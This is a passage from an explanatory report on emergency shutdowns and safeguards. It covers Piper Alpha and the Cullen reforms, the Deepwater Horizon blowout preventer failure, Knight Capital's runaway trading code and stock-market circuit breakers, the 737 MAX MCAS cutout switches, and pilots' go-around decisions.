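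### Whether an earlier stop would have saved lives

Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, because it would have deprived the fire under the gas lines of fuel. They think releasing the gas from those lines at the other platforms would almost certainly not have helped. The lines were so long and wide that emptying them through the flares would have taken days.

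The timing weakens the case that stopping the oil would have limited the disaster. If the managers had stopped it when they learned of the fire, shortly before 22:20, they would have been too late to save the Tartan gas line. To have a reasonable chance of saving it, they would have had to act some 15 minutes earlier, on the first mayday call or the loss of contact. Stopping the oil at 22:20 could still have reduced the fire and perhaps delayed the next burst, at 22:50, while many people were alive in the accommodation block. It is unknown how many of them would then have escaped.

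There is stronger evidence about the effect of another order that was never given, the order to escape. At least 81 people died in the accommodation block, where they had been trained to wait for evacuation. Smoke had covered the helicopter deck within about a minute of the explosion, and the platform's manager gave no instruction to leave. The 61 survivors found their own way to the sea, some by jumping from more than 50 metres up. According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, Cullen concluded that an order to escape might have significantly reduced the deaths in the block.

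### What Cullen's report changed

Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the authorities and the industry accepted all of them (Duckett, *Landmark Piper Alpha Cullen report now free to download*). Until then, British regulations had mostly listed required equipment and practices, which inspectors checked. Cullen thought this encouraged people to ignore hazards that no rule covered. Under the new system, each operator had to prepare a safety case, a document identifying how its installation could suffer a major accident and showing how it would control those hazards. Every installation needed one ready for acceptance by 1995, according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*. The government also moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.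 A minister hoped to complete the transfer by the end of April 1991 (Hansard, 1991).

Regulations made in 1989, before Cullen reported, required an emergency shutdown valve on the risers of offshore platforms, placed to reduce the length of exposed pipe. Occidental's management had earlier rejected seabed valves as impractical, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

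The replacement platform, Piper Bravo, has valves on both the seabed and the platform. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Piper B Reflects Piper A Safety Lessons* describes how hydraulic pressure holds each valve open against a spring, which closes it if pressure is lost. If a riser bursts above a closed seabed valve, only the gas already in that riser can feed the fire. The platform then depends much less on a quick decision by its neighbours.

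### Deepwater Horizon: from the first signs to the disconnect

American regulators did not follow the British approach. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded 20 years later, British, Norwegian and Australian rules specifically required companies to address major accidents, while US rules promoted safety without this requirement, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

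BP had leased the rig from its owner, Transocean, to drill the Macondo well off Louisiana. Electric thrusters, rather than anchors, held the floating rig in place above the well. The blowout preventer sat on the seabed, about 1,500 metres below. It was a stack of large valves that could close around the drill pipe or cut through it, and the crew could operate it from the driller's cabin or the bridge.

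On 20 April 2010, the crew were preparing to leave the well so that another facility could produce from it later. They had misread a pressure test and believed cement had sealed the bottom. They then began replacing the heavy drilling mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which was too light to hold back the oil and gas below.

Investigators reconstructed the evening from instrument data sent ashore, physical evidence and testimony. These are approximate times:

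| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 21:01 | Pressure in the drill pipe starts to rise although the pumps are running steadily |
| 21:08 | The crew stop the pumps to test the returning fluid, and the pressure keeps rising |
| 21:14 | The crew restart the pumps |
| 21:30 | They stop the pumps again to investigate an odd pressure reading |
| 21:40 | Mud begins to spill onto the rig floor |
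| 21:41 | The crew close part of the blowout preventer and send the flow to a separator on the rig |
| 21:47 | Gas alarms begin, and the drill pipe pressure jumps |
| 21:49 | The rig loses power, and two explosions follow within seconds |
| 21:53 | The bridge sends a mayday call |
| 21:56 | The subsea supervisor tries to disconnect the rig |

The pressure readings were recorded, but the time at which oil and gas entered the well is inferred from them. The drillers on duty died, so nobody knows how they interpreted the readings, although a contractor who was also monitoring the well data survived and testified. The National Commission, which President Obama set up to investigate the spill, thought the rise in pressure after 21:08 was a clear sign that the well was flowing. It also criticised the decision at 21:41 to use the separator, which could not handle so much gas. Sending the flow overboard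 might have given the crew more time.

### The inhibited alarm and the order to disconnect

Gas or fire detectors could set off Deepwater Horizon's general alarm automatically, but Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that the crew had "inhibited" this function. The detectors still reported to a panel on the bridge, where somebody had to sound the alarm by hand. Williams said that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean replied that the setting was normal practice and kept minor local alarms from waking everyone aboard. With the alarm set to manual, the bridge crew had to assess many gas alarms in about two minutes, and they did not sound the general alarm until around the time of the explosions.

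The Deepwater Horizon's crew could also have shut down the engines, which were drawing in gas and speeding up. But the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig in place, so without them it might have drifted while still attached to the well. The US Coast Guard's investigators concluded that shutting down the engines might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

The emergency disconnect was supposed to cut the drill pipe, close the well and release the rig so it could move away. It was the most drastic stop on board, and using it needlessly would have required long, expensive repairs to the connection with the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014) explains that only a person could start the disconnect, while two other emergency functions were automatic.

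It was not clear who on the Deepwater Horizon should decide to disconnect the rig from the well. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain took over when it was under way or in an emergency. Nobody had settled exactly when an emergency transferred command. According to testimony, the subsea supervisor came to the bridge after the explosions intending to disconnect, and the captain told him to calm down and not to do it yet. Someone else called out that the installation manager had to approve it. The manager, who had been injured in the explosion, then arrived and supported disconnecting. Witnesses differed on who approved what and when. The Coast Guard thought that the divided command might have affected the decision, but did not find that it caused the delay.

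When the supervisor pressed the button, the lights on the panel changed as if the sequence had started, but the rig stayed attached. The explosions had probably destroyed the cables to the seabed. If so, the delay on the bridge made no difference, because pressing the button one minute after the explosions would also have failed.

### Why the blowout preventer did not seal the well

The last mechanical defence was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that should have cut through the drill pipe and sealed the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) compares it to massive metal scissors. An automatic function called the deadman was designed to close the ram if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. It worked like a keep-alive signal, so the loss of the cables should have triggered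 it.

Two control units, the blue and yellow pods, could each operate the ram, but both had faults. In the blue pod, miswiring had drained a 27-volt battery and left the pod useless. In the yellow pod, a valve had two magnetic coils that should have pulled together, but miswiring made them oppose each other. A second fault, a drained 9-volt battery, disabled one coil and left the other free to open the valve. The two faults "fortuitously cancelled each other out", according to ISHN's *CSB says another Deepwater Horizon-like accident could occur unless industry makes changes*, so the pod could probably still operate the ram.

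The National Commission and the Chemical Safety Board disagree about what happened next. The Commission, which reported in January 2011 before engineers had finished examining the preventer, noted that the faults in the two pods would have kept the deadman from working if they had existed on the night. The Board concluded in 2014 that the deadman had worked, through the yellow pod, but that the blades had closed only partly because the drill pipe had buckled and was off centre. According to the Board, the blades punctured the pipe without sealing it and let out more oil and gas.

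Early investigations assumed that the pipe had buckled days later, according to ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon*, but the Board thought it buckled within minutes. The crew had probably sealed the space around the pipe at about 21:47, which left much higher pressure inside it than outside. Pipe is never perfectly straight, and the outer side of a slight bend is longer than the inner side, which gives the pressure more area to push on and makes the bend grow. If this explanation is correct, the crew's partly successful attempt to close the well helped cause the emergency stop to fail minutes later.

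Engineers who recovered the preventer found the wiring errors, the off-centre pipe and the partly closed ram. When the ram closed is less certain, because nobody could measure the batteries or watch the ram that night. The Board relied on examinations of the recovered equipment, pressure data and its own 2012 tests of a similar valve, so its account is more plausible than the Commission's provisional one, though still an inference. The timing matters because if the deadman never fired, better maintenance of the pods might have sealed the well that night, but if it did fire, the preventer also needed a way to cut off-centre pipe.

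The Board also found that standard tests of the deadman were inadequate and that the rig's owner had no programme for checking the critical valve in the pods. As at Salem, a system could pass its tests despite a serious fault. Drilling Contractor, an industry magazine, reported that the drilling contractors' association saw nothing in the Board's findings that required it to change its existing safety work.

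### Whether earlier activation would have saved lives on the rig

Closing the preventer soon after the pressure rose at 21:08 would very probably have saved all 11 workers, because most of the gas was still far below the rig. The Commission concluded that gas had already passed the preventer and was rising towards the deck by 21:41, when the crew first tried to close the preventer, so even a perfect seal could not have stopped that gas.

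An emergency disconnect between 21:41 and 21:49 might have reduced the amount of gas reaching the rig, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented an explosion. An automatic general alarm at 21:47 would have given people about two minutes to get away, although the men trying to control the well might have stayed at their posts.

Disconnecting the rig sooner after 21:49 would probably not have saved any of the dead, who had been working in or near the drilling area and most probably died in the explosions or shortly afterwards. It could still have cut off the fire's fuel and kept the rig afloat, if the cables had been intact and the ram had sealed the well. Instead, the rig sank two days later and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. The government temporarily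 halted deepwater drilling.

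## Automated trading: Knight Capital and market-wide halts

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, began trading far more shares than anyone had ordered. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, and disconnecting the program would not have put anyone in physical danger. Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the program went on trading for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had a similar amount of time, about 40 minutes, between the first clear sign that the well was flowing and the explosions.

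Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when a price or an index crosses a fixed limit. They have mostly operated as designed. But traders know the limit in advance, and if they rush to sell before the halt, they may trigger it, a weakness that a reactor trip does not have.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, received parent orders and split them where necessary into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, investigated the failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the SEC's findings as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

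SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

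The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS generated millions of child orders from 212 small customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

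In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the old Power Peg code still on those servers responded to the flag, and more customer orders set off the same flood. The technicians were probably following the common practice of going back to the previous version when software fails just after an update, but here the previous version contained the fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

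Even a disconnection would not have undone the trades Knight had already made. When the orders stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight's $460 million loss came from these positions.

### The limits Knight lacked

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to check orders before they reach the market. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or that is probably a mistake, such as a duplicate or an order with an abnormal price or size. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

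Knight had several safeguards, but none of them could stop SMARS:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A cap that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | Nothing connected the limit to the sending of orders |
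| A screen on which staff monitored the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| An automatic shutdown when losses reached a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault almost at once. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked further orders, and no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally.

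By a rough calculation, an automatic limit could have prevented most of Knight's loss. If the unwanted positions, which totaled $6.65 billion, grew at a steady rate, Knight added about $148 million a minute and passed the account's $2 million limit within a second. A limit that low might have halted trading many times unnecessarily, because the account also held trades from other sources. But Knight would have passed even a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds, and stopping there would have cost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to positions.

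The staff who saw the positions on screen could not quickly tell where they came from, and Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. SMARS handled roughly 1% or more of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it needlessly would also have done harm. A firm can weigh that harm against the likely loss from waiting much more easily beforehand than while the orders are going out.

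Knight had also had a chance to find the gaps in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data from a weekend exercise to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. When staff reviewed the market access rule, they listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

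### How a market-wide halt works

Knight's orders pushed some shares up and others down, so a safeguard that watched only the market as a whole would have been of little use. Market-wide circuit breakers are for a general collapse, when so many people want to sell that buyers disappear. In the United States the trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from its previous close:

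| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. The thresholds date from 2012, and NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes the same three.

A computer program triggers market-wide halts without needing an official's decision. It receives a new index value every second, compares it with the three thresholds and sends a message when the index crosses one. The exchanges' computers then suspend trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes this process. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator wrote the report with advisers from six large trading and investment firms.

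One link in the chain was manual, because CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the S&P 500, was not connected to the automatic messages. Its staff heard of each halt in March 2020 on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. By then, traders had exchanged about 4,400 contracts. A common-cause failure was also possible. The program could choose between three data feeds, but a single company calculated the index, so an error in its calculation could have reached all three. The MWCB Working Group recommended a second, independent calculation.

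Setting the thresholds has proved harder than automating the halt. The exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in a day. They set the limits at drops of 250 and 400 points, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, those limits came to represent much smaller percentage falls. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but by October of that year a 350-point drop was a fall of only 4.5%. On 27 October the Dow reached the first limit at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. It reached the second limit 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day down 7.2%.

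SEC staff considered the halts unnecessary because the market had fallen at least as far as the first limit on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. One reason was concern that the old limits might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

### The flash crash and the limits on single shares

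The new thresholds were too high for the next emergency. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. The drop never reached the 10% threshold, so the stock market stayed open. About 14% of shares and funds fell further than the market, some of them to a single cent. Regulators traced the start of the crash to a trading program, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

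The futures market had a faster safeguard. At about 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price of S&P 500 futures fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, usually a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. This set off an automatic five-second pause. After trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points, CME Group later testified.

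The five-second pause gave trading programs time to place new orders and stopped anyone from selling into a market that had almost run out of buyers. The recovery began so soon afterwards that the pause probably helped, although buyers might have returned anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after important news. A brief pause can relieve a temporary shortage of buyers, but it doesn't give people time to work out what a company is worth after a real shock.

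In June 2010 the SEC approved the first circuit breakers for single shares, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within the previous five. A system called "limit up-limit down", approved in 2012, later replaced them. It puts a moving band around each share's average price over the past five minutes and blocks trades outside it, whereas the older breakers could act only after a share had traded at an extreme price. For shares above $3, the standard band is 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for cheaper shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

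These pauses caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and trading stopped in many individual shares and funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and its price normally stays close to their value because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper, the fund or the shares, and sell the other. They cannot do this reliably while some of the shares are paused. Prices of many funds "appeared to come unhinged from their underlying value", in a phrase that Encyclopedia.pub quotes. The halts were probably not the only cause, since the market was already falling fast. Still, a rule that makes sense for each share can work badly when hundreds of connected prices stop and restart at different times.

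### The four halts of March 2020

After the flash crash, the exchanges lowered the market-wide thresholds to their present levels. Nothing triggered them until March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 and a collapse in the oil price set off the 7% halt four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
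| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some trades went through after the halts began, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them. Price swings soon fell to the level of other days that turbulent spring. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market and done no harm.

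The exchanges and trading firms were judging their own system, and the calm is weak evidence that it worked, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually swing most and would probably have settled somewhat anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a statistical comparison designed to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It found larger price swings and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concluded that, on balance, the halts helped stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that prices became more informative.

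After Salem, American reactor operators had to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting. Stock exchanges now have a similar but looser duty. Under a rule change the SEC published in 2022, they must report on any market-wide halt within six months.

### Whether a known limit attracts selling

Suppose the market is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%. An investor who has to repay a loan that afternoon may be unable to sell in time if the halt comes, so it is safer to sell now. Each sale pushes the index closer to the 7% limit and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Buyers may hold back too, for fear of owning shares they cannot resell. A market that would have steadied at a 6.5% loss could then fall 7% because of the rule. Economists call this the magnet effect. The rule can also have the opposite effect, because traders who know a pause is coming may wait for it.

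The case most often cited as evidence of a magnet effect is China in January 2016. Its new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. The breaker took effect on 4 January, and the first halt began at about 1:13 p.m. that day, according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall had reached 7%. Treacy's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks* (2016) reproduces a Bloomberg report in which a Hong Kong trader said investors had "rushed to the door" during the first stage because they feared further losses. On 7 January the market closed 29 minutes after opening, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. The authorities suspended the breaker that day, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

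The speed of the second fall suggests that the rule contributed, but Chinese shares could fall that far without it. The main Shanghai index lost 7.4% on 26 June 2015, before the breaker existed. China's market also had many inexperienced small investors, who may have been more likely to panic. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days of halts in detail and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed its adjustment to new information and increased volatility. By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that China's limits on single shares had a calming effect, but acknowledges that earlier research on such limits disagrees.

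American data are harder to interpret because the market rarely comes near a threshold. Between 1962 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days. A market that is down 6.5% has usually been falling fast, and volatility is high on such days with or without a circuit breaker. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the bad news.

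*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of investors who know that trading will stop at a certain price. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. According to MIT Sloan, the team then measured how far S&P 500 futures were from the threshold between 2013 and 2020 and found the pattern the model had predicted.

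The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea that the 7% and 13% halt thresholds pull the market down toward them. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed but never reached 13%, so it apparently settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. This is good evidence against a pull strong enough to drag the market from 6% down to 7%, or from 12% to 13%. A weaker pull could still have sped up selling over the last half a percentage point before a threshold.

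Evidence on trading just before the halts conflicts. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, although on three of the four days the market then stabilised near it. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, too soon to observe a magnet effect in share trading. The market approached the 7% threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

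In a study of S&P 500 futures, Winkelmann (2025) found that prices took longer to reach their new level after news and then systematically overshot it. Winkelmann treats this as a drawback to be weighed against the simplicity and openness of circuit breaker rules. Keeping the thresholds secret would make the rules less open, but traders could probably estimate the thresholds after a few halts.

The danger seems greatest where a second threshold lies close to the first and closes the market for the day. New York in 1997 and China in 2016 both had this arrangement, and both markets hit the second threshold soon after reopening. The current American thresholds are 6 and 7 percentage points apart, and only the last one ends the day's trading. Investors would have the strongest reason to sell early as the fall approached 20%, but the market has not come close to that level since the thresholds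 took effect, and the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

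## Aircraft: the 737 MAX and landings that should have been abandoned

Unlike an exchange, an aircraft cannot halt in flight, so its emergency stops switch off a single system or break off a manoeuvre such as a landing. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down. Switches between the pilots could cut power to this function. The first crew did not use them, and the second used them but later turned the power back on.

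### How MCAS worked and how to stop it

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps to raise or lower the nose. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting this angle so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They normally use thumb switches that run an electric motor, but can also turn a wheel by hand. Boeing added MCAS to improve the MAX's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MCAS responded to a high angle-of-attack reading by running the trim motor to push the nose down.

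The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, two flight control computers ran MCAS on alternate flights, each using the sensor on its own side. A faulty sensor could therefore affect MCAS on one flight but not the next. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, whereas reactor trip systems compare several sensors before they act.

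Pilots could interrupt MCAS with their thumb switches, but it pushed the nose down again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they let go. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully reverse MCAS's trim each time.

Earlier 737s had another safeguard. Pulling back on the column interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabiliser, so a pilot could stop a faulty trim motor by resisting it. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing designed the system to disable this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

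The remaining way to stop MCAS was to use the two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to "cutout" removed power from the motor, so neither MCAS nor the thumb switches for electric trim could move the stabiliser, and pilots had to make any further correction by hand. On the previous generation of 737s, one switch had cut off only the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working.

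Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". In its simulator tests, pilots countered the movement by pulling on the column and did not need the cutout switches. If the commands continued, Boeing expected crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for it, which included using the switches. The tests did not reproduce the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off.

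### Three crews with similar faults

| Flight | What the crew had been told | Cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Used, restored, used again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Not used | Crashed after about 11 minutes, killing all 189 aboard |
| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | To expect repeated nose-down trim after a sensor fault | Used, then restored | Crashed after about 6 minutes, killing all 157 aboard |

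Both Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. Engineers had replaced its left sensor on 28 October with one that read 21 degrees too high, and their installation test did not reveal the error.

On flight 043, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain compared the instruments, found his own unreliable and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and used the cutout switches to cut power to its motor. A few minutes later he restored the power, but the automatic trimming resumed almost at once, so he cut it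 off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The captain recorded the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light in the maintenance log, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Maintenance staff therefore worked on the air-pressure lines and left the faulty sensor in place. The captain also wrote in a safety report that another automatic trim function had run in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

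A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the fault. Boeing intended every MAX to have this warning, but a software error made it appear only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

The captain's stick shaker on flight 610 began as the nose lifted off the runway. Within about 40 seconds, the crew also had a take-off configuration warning, a brake warning and messages that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these alerts identified the stabiliser as the problem. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the flight had a control problem, gave it eight new headings in under eight minutes. The first officer took nearly four minutes to find and start reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which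 did not direct the crew to the cutout switches.

In just over five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew used the thumb switches to trim it back up. A runaway motor would normally run continuously, but this one stopped whenever a pilot used the switches, so each correction seemed to work. The moving trim wheel was not a clear sign of trouble either, because another automatic function routinely turns it during take-off and climb.

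The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed up in short bursts totalling about 10 seconds while MCAS trimmed down for about 23 seconds. The first officer pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds (about 47 kg), although certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for pitch control, even briefly and with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover.

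### Ethiopian 302 and the limits of the cutout

In November 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned 737 MAX operators, including the Ethiopian crew's airline, that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. If this happened, pilots were to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. A note added that they could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column. Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's directive named MCAS.

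Shortly after Ethiopian 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. According to KNKT's summary of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019), the flight data included four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabiliser. The crew had used the cutout switches after the second movement, and these blocked the third command.

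The switches stopped the stabiliser but did not return it to its earlier position. It stayed at about 2.3 units on the trim scale, compared with 4.6 before MCAS first acted, so the aircraft was still heavily trimmed nose-down. The crew tried to correct this by hand but could not.

Speed was probably a large part of the reason. When pilots pull back to keep the nose up, they raise the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, and the resulting air load on the tail resists the correction they need to make with the wheel. For a given tail position and air density, this load grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 1.85 times as great at 340 knots as at 250. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft had passed its 340-knot limit. Manuals for early 737s described a procedure in which pilots briefly relaxed the column, turned the wheel while the load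 was lower, and then pulled up again. But the aircraft loses height with each attempt, and this crew had little to spare.

About half a minute before the crash, the crew restored electric power, presumably so that their thumb switches would work again. They made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The captain of Lion Air 043 had also restored the power, but his aircraft was already under control, and he cut the power again at once.

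The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands based on the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that it did not adequately address human performance. The crew could have made the trim wheel easier to turn by reducing thrust early, or used more electric trim before cutting power to the trim motor. But they had to work this out at low height with the stick shaker active, and the November warning had described electric trim as optional. The evidence supports blaming the design for creating the emergency, though the crew's handling of speed and trim affected their chance of surviving it.

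### Landings that crews should abandon

Pilots can break off a landing without any special switch. They add thrust, climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Airlines generally require one if the approach is unstable below a certain height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, descent rate, path or landing configuration is outside set limits.

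Crews seldom comply with go-around policies. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) report, based on earlier research, that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Up to 4% of approaches are unstable, so a million approaches would include as many as 40,000 unstable ones. Crews would abandon about 1,200 of these and land from the other 38,800.

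To find out why, a consultancy called the Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots online for the study. It asked them to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach that they had continued to landing. Pilots who had recently experienced both were randomly assigned one of the two, so that differences in the answers would not simply reflect different kinds of pilot. These are the average scores for that group:

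| Statement or influence | Went around | Landed |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of the instability on the decision (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Influence of experience (1 to 4) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Influence of pressure from peers or the profession to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
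| We should not have made the decision we did (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Most of the pilots who landed thought they could manage the situation, and few blamed pressure from their employer. Many considered the airline's limits unrealistic. Across the whole survey, 56% of those recalling a go-around said somebody had prompted the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who had landed. Fewer than half of the pilots said their company reprimanded crews for continuing an unstable approach.

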